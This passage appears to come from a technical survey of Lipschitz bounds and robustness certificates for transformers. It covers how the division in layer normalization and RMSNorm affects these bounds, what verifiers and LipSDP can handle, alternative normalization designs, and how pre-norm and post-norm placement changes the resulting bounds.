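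Pauli and colleagues also show why a component may need its own constraint. MaxMin can be rewritten exactly using max(0, x) and a few matrices, which LipSDP already handles. For this version, LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of √2 ≈ 1.41, although the true constant is 1, because the inequalities for the parts allow combinations that the function never produces.

The original LipSDP paper allowed multipliers that link different entries, but Pauli and colleagues point out that the lemma behind this step is incorrect and that the multipliers must be diagonal. Fazlyab and colleagues have a valid version for one input, which relies on every entry passing through the same function. This version fails for differences between two inputs.

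For example, let the input to max(0, x) move from (0, −2) to (1, 0). Then Δx = (1, 2), and the output changes by (1, 0). The first input entry minus the second falls by 1, while the same difference in the output rises by 1. A linking constraint would require 1·(−1 − 1) ≥ 0, which is false. A general Λ for φ fails in the same way when two inputs are compared, although it is valid for a single input.

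No quadratic constraint for layer normalization or RMSNorm appears to have been published. Kim and colleagues analyze layer normalization but derive only a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) covers convolutions, pooling, residual connections, state space models and several kinds of activation, but does not list normalization or attention. The nearest published case is softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. Like φ, softmax acts on a whole vector and is the gradient of a convex function. Fazlyab and colleagues give it slope limits of 0 and 1.

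The constraints for φ above are therefore derived from standard facts about convex functions and unit vectors. They cover only part of a transformer. Attention multiplies the softmax weights by vectors that depend on the same input, so a full certificate also needs a constraint for that product.

### The size of the problem

For a vector with 4,096 entries, Λ and S together contain about 16.8 million free numbers per token and layer, while the incremental constraint has one. With that constraint, the normalization multipliers add little computation, and the main difficulty is the size of the matrix whose eigenvalues the solver has to control.

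In LipSDP, this matrix has a row for every neuron. For one token in a model with 48 normalization layers of width 4,096, the outputs of φ alone account for 196,608 rows, and storing a dense matrix of that size in 64-bit numbers takes about 309 gigabytes. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 times as many rows. In a simple chain of layers, most blocks are zero, which helps, but attention links the tokens and residual connections link distant layers, so fewer blocks are zero.

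Solving a separate problem for each layer can reduce the computation. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) shows that, if each activation function is assumed only to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the best value for each layer is the square of its largest singular value. But multiplying these values gives the product bound again, and the computation per layer still grows with the cube of the width. The paper reduces it further with random projections, but these preserve the bound only with high probability, so a certificate would need a separate exact check.

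Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the solver while keeping the links between layers. Any multipliers that satisfy LipSDP's matrix inequality give a valid bound, even if they are not the best ones, so they can be computed layer by layer from a formula. An earlier method of this type, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a multiple of the identity matrix at each layer, which is the form that φ permits. The rescaled map κφ has slopes between 0 and 1, so the same formula applies once the next matrix is divided by κ.

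In the earlier pair of layers, the first doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second does the reverse. With κφ between them, the product rule still gives a bound of 4, but ECLipsE-Fast gives 2.87. Syed and Hu's ECLipsE-SN scales the multiplier by a number between 0 and 2, and setting that number to 1.88 lowers the bound to about 2.13. This bound is the true constant for vectors at the floor when ε is close to zero.

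Syed and Hu's other formulas use general diagonal multipliers, which are valid for max(0, x) but not for φ. In this example, diagonal multipliers would give a bound of 1. That bound would be correct with max(0, x) between the two layers, because each coordinate is doubled once and halved once. But φ mixes the coordinates through their shared divisor, so a certificate based on that bound would understate the true constant by more than half. Their formulas also assume a plain chain of layers, so a transformer would need a version that includes the residual connections.

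## Fourth view: change or remove the division

The approaches so far bound an already trained layer as tightly as possible. A designer can instead train the network with a layer that is easier to bound. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the general case for this in *Lipschitz Thinking*. Even a sharp estimate of an ordinary trained network's Lipschitz constant doesn't automatically give large certified radii, because nothing in training pushed the decision boundary away from the inputs. If the constant is known and small from the start, training can aim for large gaps between the class scores, and a single run of the model gives both a prediction and its certified radius.

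For Euclidean distance, the certified radius is m/(√2·L), where m is the lead and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole vector of scores. The √2 appears because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the distance the vector moves. With L = 1, the certified radius for a lead of 0.2 is about 0.14.

### A larger epsilon

The mildest change is to keep the formula and raise ε. Raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 reduces the Lipschitz constant of φ from 316 to 3.2. If the attention and feed-forward constants are 1, Emadi's bound for one transformer layer falls from about 100,000 to 17.

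The price is weaker normalization of small vectors. With ε = 0.1, φ turns a vector with RMS 1 into one with RMS 0.95, but a vector with RMS 0.1 comes out at only 0.30. A larger gain can make up for the loss, but the gain also multiplies the constant. Suppose that typical inputs have RMS s₀ and should come out with RMS 1. The gain must then be √(s₀² + ε)/s₀, and the constant of the layer is

√(1/ε + 1/s₀²).

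This stays above 1/s₀ for any ε. Any other design that maps the zero vector to itself also has a constant of at least 1/s₀, because it has to move a vector at distance s₀ from zero to distance 1. If typical activations have RMS 0.01 and the next sublayer needs RMS 1, the constant is at least 100 with or without a division.

For s₀ = 1, the tradeoff looks like this.

| ε | Constant of the layer | Output RMS for input RMS 0.1 | Output RMS for input RMS 10 |
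|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 316 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 3.16 |
| no division | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |

Raising ε to 0.1 provides most of the benefit. It reduces the constant by a factor of 95, while large vectors still come out at nearly the standard size. Beyond ε = 1 the layer mostly stops normalizing, and in the limit of large ε it only multiplies by 1/s₀.

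This arithmetic doesn't show whether a network trains as well with ε = 0.1, but one paper suggests that tiny values may cause trouble. In *LIPSHIFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) trained an image classifier to keep its Lipschitz constant low. They report that its normalization layer, which applies the usual formula to groups of channels, was hard to optimize because ε was on the order of 10⁻⁶. A larger ε would have addressed that problem directly, but they removed the division instead.

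### Why verifiers struggle with the division

Without the division, layer normalization becomes

γ ⊙ (x − μ) + β,

which is linear, with a constant of at most max|γᵢ|. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* adopted this layer in 2020 because its verifier could do little with the standard one.

The obstacle is the same as with norm floors. The verifier's linear lower bound on a squared deviation is 0 whenever the deviation's range includes 0. The bound has to be a tangent line that never goes below zero, because a square root comes later, and the horizontal line at zero is the only such tangent. When every entry's range includes 0, the lower bound on the divisor is √ε.

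For example, a vector with 256 entries, half of them 1 and half −1, has σ = 1. If it can move by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.1, any single entry can cross zero, so all 256 ranges include 0. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the verifier's bounds show only that the divisor is at least 0.0032 and its reciprocal at most 316. But the entries can't all move that far at once. The movement has an RMS of at most 1.1/16 ≈ 0.07, so σ stays above 0.93 and its reciprocal below 1.08.

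The extreme case also loosens the verifier's bounds at other values of σ. The upper bound for the reciprocal is a straight line between the two ends of the curve, and in this example the line is still above 100 at σ = 1, where the true value is 1.

The triangle inequality used earlier for norm floors would fix the example, since it gives the 0.93 directly. In deeper layers, it requires a good bound on how far the whole vector can move, which ranges for individual entries don't provide.

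### Experiments with and without the division

To measure the effect, *Robustness Verification for Transformers* compared small sentiment classifiers trained from scratch with standard layer normalization, with centering only, and with neither. The models had one or two layers and used vectors of 256 entries. The two data sets were Yelp, which contains reviews of businesses, and SST, which contains sentences from film reviews. The verifier searched for the largest radius within which one word's vector could move without changing the predicted sentiment.

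The experiment also included an upper limit on that radius, the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that changes the prediction when substituted. The table gives the certified radius as a share of this limit, for Euclidean distance, averaged over word positions and ten test sentences.

| Data and depth | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, centering only | Accuracy, neither | Certified share, standard | Certified share, centering only | Certified share, neither |
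|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 0.13% | 48% | 49% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% | 15% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 0.082% | 69% | 71% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the division lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point and raised the certified share by a factor of at least 350. Centering barely affected the share, so the division had kept it low.

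The shares are a fairer comparison than the radii, because the nearest label-changing word was about 15 units away in the standard models and roughly 1 unit or less in the others. These distances probably differ because a normalization layer right after the word vectors makes their overall scale almost irrelevant. On Yelp with one layer, the radii were 0.019 and 0.483, which differ by a factor of only 25.

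The experiment doesn't show that the standard models were fragile because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a network can be robust without being certifiable. The 0.13% share could come from a loose verifier, from real sensitivity to movements that don't correspond to any word, or from both.

Removing the division does not solve the problem of depth either. With centering only, the share on Yelp fell from 48% with one layer to 14% with two and 7% with three. According to the same study, pretrained models such as BERT are too difficult to verify tightly.

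*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) reduces the remaining looseness in attention by tightening the bounds on products of two uncertain numbers, which attention uses throughout. Over a rectangle of possible values, two natural planes bound the surface z = xy from above, and the 2020 verifier always used the same one. The newer method mixes them, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each product, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent until the proof succeeds.

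With six layers it certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the older verifier's, though with one layer the two were close. But the average time on SST with six layers rose from 11 seconds to 974.

For this comparison, the researchers trained classifiers that still used "normalization without variance calculation". They also tested TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model on which they certified radii up to about 2.7 times as large, but they describe the normalization only for the standard models. The study therefore shows progress on attention but gives little reason to think that the division has become easier to verify.

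In *Are Transformers More Robust?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used exact verification to find the smallest input change that alters a prediction. Their application warns when a car is about to leave its lane, using ten time steps of 14 measurements each. They replaced softmax with sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative, and removed the division so that the solver could work with tighter ranges.

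A separate accuracy comparison included all three forms of normalization. The one-layer sparsemax model predicted the direction of departure correctly in 98.0% of cases with the standard layer and 98.3% with either centering only or no normalization. Its predictions of the time of departure were within a tenth of a second in 87.2% of cases with the standard layer, 88.5% with centering only and 90.4% with no normalization. With two layers the differences were smaller, and having no normalization was again slightly better.

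They reported exact verification only for the centered version. The problem had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables even with one layer and changes to only the last time step. Two shortcuts cut the average solving time over five test cases from 2,367 seconds to 223. The networks had only about 1,600 neurons, so we can't infer much from the accuracy results about models that need normalization to keep dozens of layers trainable.

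### CenterNorm and the division inside attention

The same linear layer has also appeared under the name CenterNorm, for a different purpose. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, wanted image transformers that train stably, and proposed

CN(x) = γ ⊙ (D/(D − 1))·(I − (1/D)11ᵀ)x + β,

where D is the number of entries. With gains of 1, the Lipschitz constant is exactly D/(D − 1), because centering alone has constant 1. They describe the factor as a heuristic that offsets the contraction caused by centering. Centering shrinks only one direction, the one in which all entries change equally, and the factor brings the average of the eigenvalues back to 1. It costs little. For vectors of 4,096 entries, 48 such layers together multiply the bound by only 1.012.

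Menon and colleagues omit the factor D/(D − 1) from CenterNorm, so the constant is exactly 1 when the gains are 1. They still give D/(D − 1) as the theoretical bound, which is valid but slightly too large for their formula.

CenterNorm does not limit the size of its output, so attention can again receive vectors of any size. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over the set of all such vectors.

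LipsFormer therefore changes attention too. It rescales the query, key and value vectors, from which attention computes its weights and its output, by dividing each by √(‖v‖² + ε). The division has moved from the normalization layer into attention, and ε has moved with it. For N tokens, the Euclidean bound that Qi and colleagues prove for one attention head is

(2ντ(N − 1)(N‖W_K‖ + ‖W_Q‖) + 2νN‖W_V‖)/√ε,

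where ν and τ are scale factors and the W's are the weight matrices for keys, queries and values. With ten tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵ and every scale factor and matrix norm equal to 1, the bound is about 69,000.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, add that the official LipsFormer code may set ε to zero in this step, in which case no finite bound exists. Anyone who removes the division to obtain a certificate has to check the whole network for other places where it remains.

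LipsFormer did well as a design for stable training. One version reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image data set, without warmup (the usual gradual increase of the learning rate at the start of training). Another, with 24 million parameters, reached 83.5%. But its Lipschitz guarantee applies only to the network at initialization, because training does not constrain the weights.

Menon and colleagues did aim for certificates. They avoided the problem with attention by starting from a network that instead shifts some channels between image positions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their model classified 71.8% of test images correctly, and 63.2% both correctly and with a certified radius of 36/255, or 0.14. An earlier certified transformer that kept a modified form of attention classified 75.1% correctly, but only 33.1% with a certificate.

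The result can't be attributed to CenterNorm alone, because the activation function, pooling, feed-forward blocks and training objective also changed. A convolutional residual network of the same size did even better. When both models also trained on generated images, the convolutional network certified 78.1% of the test set, compared with 65.2% for the model with CenterNorm.

The certified radii may also be too large. At test time, Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by 1 minus the dropout rate, the fraction of values randomly set to zero during training. But PyTorch's dropout does nothing at test time, so if their network uses it, the full constant applies. With a dropout rate of 10%, the radii would then be 11% too large.

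### Elementwise substitutes

Another design keeps the output bounded without dividing by anything. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the normalization layer with

γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a learned number and tanh squeezes each entry to between −1 and 1. The slope of tanh(αx) is α(1 − tanh²(αx)), which is largest at zero, where it equals α. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most |α|·max|γᵢ|. A variant called Derf uses the error function, whose steepest slope is 2/√π, so its constant is about 13% larger for the same α. No ε appears anywhere, though a certificate does need the trained value of α.

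This suits the methods of the earlier sections well. Before the gain and bias, the output has norm at most √d, as with φ, so attention still receives vectors from a bounded set. Each entry passes through its own function, so a solver such as LipSDP can use a separate multiplier for every entry, which is not possible with φ. A verifier based on linear bounds needs only a pair of lines per entry and does not have to bound a shared divisor.

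The drawback is that a vector's large entries no longer reduce the effect of changes to its small ones. RMSNorm multiplies a small change to the second entry of (100, 0) by 0.014, because the large first entry makes the divisor large. Dynamic Tanh with α = 0.5 multiplies the same change by 0.5, whatever the first entry is.

*Normalization-free transformers are subcritical*, a blog post, analyzes how replacing layer normalization with a tanh-like function affects a deep network at initialization. In a pre-norm residual network, each block adds to the residual stream, so the mean square of its entries grows in proportion to the number of blocks. Layer normalization divides by the root of that mean square, so block l's contribution to the squared sensitivity shrinks like 1/l. With a tanh-like function, only entries near zero pass changes on, and the share of such entries shrinks more slowly,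 like 1/√l.

The difference compounds over many blocks. If block l multiplies the squared sensitivity by 1 + 1/l, the product over 100 blocks is 101. If the factor is 1 + 1/√l instead, the product is about 15 million. These figures omit the constants of proportionality, which depend on the network, but the post derives both kinds of growth.

The post also includes measurements on image transformers. In a 128-layer network at initialization, gradients grew as the theory predicts, although the theory leaves out attention. In a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a version with Dynamic Tanh diverged without warmup, and with a large α it trained stably only at the lowest learning rate tested. A smaller α made training more stable but could slow it down. The runs lasted only 30 epochs, so they are evidence about stability early in training rather than final accuracy.

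For moderate α, Dynamic Tanh thus has a much better worst-case sensitivity than the standard layer, which is the quantity a certificate depends on. However, its average sensitivity is worse in a deep network at initialization, and training depends more on the average than on the worst case.

### No normalization at all

Newhouse and colleagues removed every normalization layer, including the ones inside attention, and controlled the weights instead. After each training step they limit how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector, with sizes measured by RMS. They also replace the residual sum x + f(x) with a weighted average,

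((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·f(x),

where N is the number of layers. If f has constant 1, the average has constant 1 as well, whereas the ordinary sum can double a change at every block. They also rescale attention so that it has constant 1 for inputs with RMS of at most 1.

The table gives the bounds they computed. They measured the change in each text at the token that changes most. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

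| Model and text | Limit on each matrix | Proved Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million parameters, Shakespeare | about 2 | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 145 million parameters, internet text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Baseline with normalization, internet text | none | none | 39.4% |

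On Shakespeare, the small model had a lower loss than a larger published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the two used different training methods and the baseline may not have been well tuned. On internet text, the model with a useful bound (10) predicted barely half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Another model matched the baseline, but it trained on four times as much text, and its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful for a certificate.

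The last figure shows that large weights, as well as the division, can produce huge bounds. With a limit of 16 on each matrix, a feed-forward block with two matrices can have a constant of 256. If N = 24, the weighted average still multiplies the bound by (23 + 256)/24, or about 12, at each such block. The earlier formula for 24 pre-norm layers with ε = 10⁻⁵ gives a bound of about 10¹²⁰, on the generous assumption that attention and feed-forward sublayers have constant 1. In the matched model, the large weights alone produce a far larger bound.

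The bound may also be very loose. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the matched model and 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that ordinary text stays far from the worst case, but it doesn't prove a smaller bound.

The small bounds may need a slight correction. Newhouse and colleagues divide their activation function by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so that the steepest slope becomes 1. According to the main text, they then divide the feed-forward constant by 1.1289 again, which is not justified for a Lipschitz constant. With every matrix limited to 1, correcting this would raise the final bound by at most about 12%, from 10 to roughly 11.

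### Large models keep the division

The main objection to this approach is that large deployed models still use the division. DeepSeek V4 and gpt-oss-20b both have a normalization ε in their configuration files, and *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical* describes pre-norm layer normalization as dominant in practice. A certificate for a redesigned network does not apply to these models. Their developers would have to retrain them, or at least adapt them to the new layer and measure any loss in performance.

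It is less clear whether such models need the division. The 145-million-parameter model matched a well-tuned baseline without it, but gpt-oss-20b is more than 100 times as large. Newhouse and colleagues leave open whether training would stay stable at larger scales. When they removed both normalization and the limits on the weights, training diverged even at 145 million parameters. Something has to keep the activations under control, and the models that used constraints in place of normalization either had much lower accuracy or used more training data.

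A larger ε avoids most of these difficulties because it leaves the layer almost unchanged for vectors of ordinary size. Raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1 in a trained model shrinks the output by less than 5% when the input's RMS is at least 1, and by more in layers with smaller inputs. A developer could measure the effect on the model's loss without retraining, then decide whether brief further training would repair any increase.

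## Whether normalization comes before or after the residual sum

The division in normalization can come before or after the residual sum. In a pre-norm sublayer, x + f(N(x)), it acts only on the copy of the vector that enters f. In a post-norm sublayer, N(x + f(x)), it acts on the sum, so everything that passes from one sublayer to the next goes through it. The placement affects how the steep region near the origin enters the bound for the whole network and how close to the origin the vectors can get.

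### The bound for one layer

As before, L_N, L_A and L_F are the Lipschitz constants of normalization, attention and the feed-forward sublayer.

In the pre-norm attention sublayer, x + A(N(x)), the term x changes exactly as much as the input does, and the term A(N(x)) changes at most L_N·L_A times as much. The constant of the sum is therefore at most 1 + L_N·L_A. The same argument applies to the feed-forward sublayer, and multiplying the two gives the bound for a full layer:

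pre-norm: (1 + L_N·L_A)(1 + L_N·L_F)

In the post-norm version, the sum x + A(x) changes at most 1 + L_A times as much as the input, and the normalization multiplies that by L_N. This happens twice per layer:

post-norm: L_N²(1 + L_A)(1 + L_F)

Emadi proves both bounds for layer normalization and lists RMSNorm among the open extensions. But the proofs use only the normalization's Lipschitz constant and the limit on its output size. RMSNorm has both, so the bounds carry over to it.

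With gains of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, L_N is 316 if nothing is known about the activations. The table shows the bounds for sublayers of different strengths.

| L_A and L_F | Pre-norm layer | Post-norm layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,064 | 121,000 |
| 0.01 | 17.3 | 102,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.73 | 100,200 |
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 |

As the sublayers weaken, the pre-norm bound approaches 1, while the post-norm bound approaches L_N². If the sublayers output zero, a pre-norm layer passes its input on unchanged, but a post-norm layer still normalizes twice. At the origin, each normalization multiplies small changes by 316, so the 100,000 in the last row is the true constant of that post-norm layer.

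For a single sublayer with constant L, the pre-norm bound is 1 + L_N·L and the post-norm bound is L_N + L_N·L. The post-norm bound minus the pre-norm bound is L_N − 1 for any L, so post-norm has the larger bound when L_N is above 1 and the smaller one when L_N is below 1. For example, if every vector entering a normalization had an RMS of at least 2, L_N would be 0.5, and a sublayer with constant 0.1 would have a bound of 1.05 in pre-norm and 0.55 in post-norm.

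### The size of the vectors that enter attention

Both placements limit the size of the vectors that attention receives, which keeps L_A finite. Emadi shows that the output of layer normalization has an RMS of at most max|γᵢ| + max|βᵢ| for any input. In pre-norm, attention receives this output directly. In post-norm, attention receives the residual stream, which is the output of the preceding normalization. Only the first post-norm layer needs a separate limit, because no normalization precedes it.

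Write B for this limit. For a head of width d_h with query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, Emadi's attention constant contains the term

‖W_V‖ + (2dB²/√d_h)·‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖‖W_V‖.

L_A is the sum of these terms over all heads, times the norm of the output matrix. The ‖W_V‖ term bounds the effect of changing the vectors that attention averages, and the other term bounds the effect of changing the weights in the average. B is squared in the latter term, so doubling the largest gain quadruples that term when there is no bias.

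In a model with d = 1,280 and 20 heads of width 64, setting B and every matrix norm to 1 gives 321 per head and 6,420 in total. The table's L_A = 1 is therefore very optimistic for attention of ordinary width, unless the weight matrices have norms well below 1.

Knowing the attention weights at a particular input can reduce this number. Emadi proves that the exact sensitivity of softmax is θ = 4q(1 − q), where q is the total weight of one group when the tokens are divided into two groups with totals as equal as possible. Here, changes in the scores are measured by the largest entry and changes in the weights by the sum of their absolute values. A token that splits its attention evenly has θ = 1, and one that puts 90% of it on a single token has θ = 0.36. For small changes around a known input, the second term of the constant is multiplied by the largest θ in the head.

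In practice this makes little difference. In the trained pre-norm models that Emadi sampled, the median θ was at least 0.995 at every sampled layer and checkpoint, even though attention had become much more concentrated during training. Some tokens had far lower values, but the bound uses the largest value.

### The identity term in the pre-norm Jacobian

The Jacobians differ in a way that the bounds for one layer do not fully show. Take two attention sublayers, and let A₁ and A₂ be the Jacobians of attention and N₁ and N₂ those of normalization. In pre-norm, write Jₖ = AₖNₖ. The Jacobian of the pair is

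(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

In post-norm it is

N₂(I + A₂)N₁(I + A₁) = N₂N₁ + N₂A₂N₁ + N₂N₁A₁ + N₂A₂N₁A₁.

The pre-norm expansion contains the identity matrix I, which corresponds to the change that travels along the residual stream without passing through any sublayer. In post-norm, every term contains every normalization factor. With 24 sublayers, even a change that bypasses all the attention sublayers is multiplied by N₂₄···N₁.

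The identity term does not guarantee that a change survives, because the other terms may cancel it. Emadi gives a scalar example in which the sublayers alternately multiply a change by 1 + a and 1 − a. With a = 0.5, the change shrinks to about 3% of its original size after 24 sublayers.

Yang and colleagues explain that a pre-norm model applies one more normalization after the last layer. The Jacobian of that normalization multiplies the whole expansion, including I. A change that stays on the residual stream is therefore divided once in a pre-norm model and once per sublayer in a post-norm model.

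The final normalization also seems hard to leave out. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies language models that run the same block several times, reports that a final normalization before the output layer is important for stable training. It also reports that a version without learned gains works about as well as one with them. For a certificate, leaving out the gains is an advantage because it removes the factor max|γᵢ|.

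### Placement and training

Pre-norm replaced post-norm because it is easier to train. Emadi compared the two in 36-layer models with 774 million parameters, using three random seeds for each placement and short runs of 2,000 updates (131 million tokens). All three pre-norm models reached a loss of about 4.51. One post-norm model reached 4.98, and the other two stalled near 7.67 after about 250 updates. The post-norm runs also had more sudden jumps in gradient size (35 per run, against 9 for pre-norm).

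In the two stalled models, the gradients in the first 34 layers were at most 0.000007, compared with 0.04 in the last layer. Attention also stayed almost uniform, so these models probably learned little about how tokens relate to each other. Emadi does not claim that the missing identity term caused this, and the runs do not test that explanation.

*Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (Chen and Wei, 2026) gives a simple account of how gradients vanish in post-norm models. If x and f(x) both have RMS 1 and point in unrelated directions, their sum has RMS √2. Normalization divides the sum by √2, so it multiplies changes by about 0.71. Over 24 sublayers, the part of the gradient that passes through the shortcut shrinks by a factor of 4,096. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes from the Jacobian of layer normalization that large sums weaken the gradient.

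Yang and colleagues instead attribute the instability of post-norm to exploding gradients. *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that gradients can either shrink or explode, because the size of the Jacobian is below 1 for large sums and above 1 for small ones.

A bound that suits a certificate can therefore be bad for training. If every sum had an RMS of at least √2 and every sublayer a constant of 0.1, the post-norm bound would be 0.78 per sublayer. That is excellent for a certificate, but over many sublayers it leaves the early layers with too little gradient. Small sums are the dangerous ones for a certificate because they raise the bound.

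Tuning can rescue some post-norm models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) sampled more than 1,100 configurations of post-norm models and 384 of pre-norm models, all with 4 to 134 million parameters. Post-norm models were harder to tune throughout, and pre-norm models improved more with size.

### Twenty-four weak sublayers

The following example compares the placements in a stack of 24 sublayers. Each sublayer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.1 and adds a vector with an RMS of at most 0.1 at every token. Gains are 1, biases are 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The size of a change to a text is the RMS of the change at the token that changes most.

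If nothing is known about the activations, a pre-norm sublayer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + 0.1 × 316 = 32.6, and 24 sublayers give a bound of about 2 × 10³⁶. A post-norm sublayer has a constant of at most 316 × 1.1 = 348, and 24 of them give about 10⁶¹. The pre-norm bound is smaller by a factor of about 10²⁵, but both are too large to be useful.

Now suppose that every vector entering the pre-norm stack has an RMS of at least 3. Each sublayer can shorten it by at most 0.1, so the floors at the 24 normalizations are 3, 2.9, 2.8 and so on down to 0.7. With a floor of r, the normalization has a constant of at most 1/r, and the product of the sublayer bounds is

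(1 + 0.1/3)(1 + 0.1/2.9)···(1 + 0.1/0.7) = (3.1/3)(3/2.9)···(0.8/0.7).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 3.1/0.7, or about 4.4. The vector leaves the stack with an RMS of at least 0.6, so the final normalization multiplies the bound by at most 1.67, giving 7.4.

If the starting RMS is only known to be at least 1, its lower bounds at successive normalizations are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, down to 0.1 at the tenth. The sensitivity bound for those ten sublayers is 1.1/0.1 = 11. After that, the RMS has no positive lower bound, so each of the remaining 14 sublayers contributes a factor of 32.6, and the bound for all 24 is about 2 × 10²².

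With post-norm, by contrast, if the input has RMS 1, the first sum has an RMS of at least 0.9. Normalization then returns the RMS to almost exactly 1 (ε lowers it by less than one part in 100,000), so the next sum also has an RMS of at least about 0.9. Each sublayer has a constant of at most 1.1/0.9 = 1.22, so the product over 24 sublayers is at most about 120.

| Placement | What is known about the input | Bound for 24 sublayers | With final normalization |
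|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | nothing | 2 × 10³⁶ | 7 × 10³⁸ |
| Pre-norm | RMS at least 1 | 2 × 10²² | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Pre-norm | RMS at least 3 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Post-norm | nothing | 10⁶¹ | not needed |
| Post-norm | RMS 1 | 120 | not needed |
| Post-norm | RMS at least 3 | 38 | not needed |

Post-norm restores its RMS floor at every sublayer, whereas pre-norm's floor depends on the starting RMS and can fall to zero as sublayers are added. But post-norm's sensitivity bound grows by a factor of about 1.22 per sublayer, reaching about 15,000 after 48. A pre-norm stack of that depth needs a starting RMS above 4.7 to keep a positive floor at its last sublayer, and with a starting RMS of 5 its bound is 17. For 24 sublayers, pre-norm has the smaller bound before the final normalization once the starting RMS exceeds about 2.32.

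The bounds of 4.4 and 120 can be reached, apart from the tiny effect of ε. This happens when every sublayer multiplies the first coordinate of its input by −0.1 and all the others by 0.1, and the starting vector points along the first coordinate. The vector then loses as much length as the limits allow, while a small change in any other coordinate grows by these factors. Some choices of sublayers can also bring a pre-norm vector with starting RMS 1 to the origin and keep it there. To improve on 10²², a proof must therefore assume more about the sublayers than these two limits.

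A certificate around a single known text can use that text's RMS values. If the residual stream for that text has an RMS of at least 1 at every normalization, the constant for comparing it with any other text is at most 1.99, as derived earlier. Each pre-norm sublayer then contributes a factor of at most 1.2, and the bound for all 24 is about 78. This bound does not require a minimum RMS for the altered texts.

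### When post-norm fails to renew its floor

The post-norm floor exists only if the sublayer's output has a smaller RMS than the normalized vector it is added to. If sublayers can add a vector with RMS 1, they can cancel the stream completely, and no sublayer has a floor. A large starting vector does not help, because the first normalization removes the extra length. In pre-norm, the extra length would remain until the sublayers cancelled it.

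Under this condition, one can prove the lower bound that Cheng and colleagues assume for the length of z + h(z). If h(0) = 0 and h has a Lipschitz constant s below 1, then h(z) is at most s times as long as z, so the sum is at least (1 − s) times as long as z. Since z is the output of the previous normalization, its length is known, and the lower bound follows for every layer after the first. With s = 0.1 and gains of 1, the resulting bound per sublayer is again 1.1/0.9.

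Unequal gains weaken the guarantee. After the gain, the output of RMSNorm has an RMS between about min|γᵢ| and max|γᵢ|. If the gains run from 0.5 to 2, a vector along a coordinate with gain 0.5 comes out with RMS 0.5. The next division doubles a small change perpendicular to that vector, and if the change lies along a coordinate with gain 2, the gain doubles it again. In post-norm, such a change therefore grows by a factor of 4 at every normalization, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ over 24 of them, even if the sublayers output zero. In pre-norm, the gains affect the residual stream only through the sublayers, so they have no effect if the sublayers output zero.

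For layer normalization, whose floor applies to the standard deviation, the signs of the gains matter too. For example, layer normalization with gains of 1 and −1 normalizes (2, 0) to (1, −1), which the gains turn into (1, 1). This vector has RMS 1 but standard deviation 0, so the next layer normalization is at its steepest there.

Sharing one gain and one bias across all coordinates would prevent both problems. The output would have a known standard deviation, and the next centering would remove the bias. Trochelmann and colleagues use this form of layer normalization, although they chose it to make training easier rather than to obtain a bound.

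### Strengthening the shortcut

Several recent post-norm designs change the balance between the shortcut and the sublayer. DeepNorm, as Chen and Wei describe it, normalizes αx + f(x). For the decoder-only design that most language models use, α is the fourth root of the depth L. Their own design, KEEL, uses the total number of sublayers as α and also normalizes the input of f:

N(αx + f(N(x))).

In the 24-sublayer example with input RMS 1, the sum now has an RMS of at least α − 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most α + 0.1, so the bound per sublayer is (α + 0.1)/(α − 0.1). With α = 1, as in ordinary post-norm, the bound across all 24 sublayers is about 120. It falls to 8.8 for DeepNorm's α of 2.2 (taking L as 24) and to 1.22 for α = 24. These figures use the same formula for every sublayer, although KEEL treats its first layer differently.

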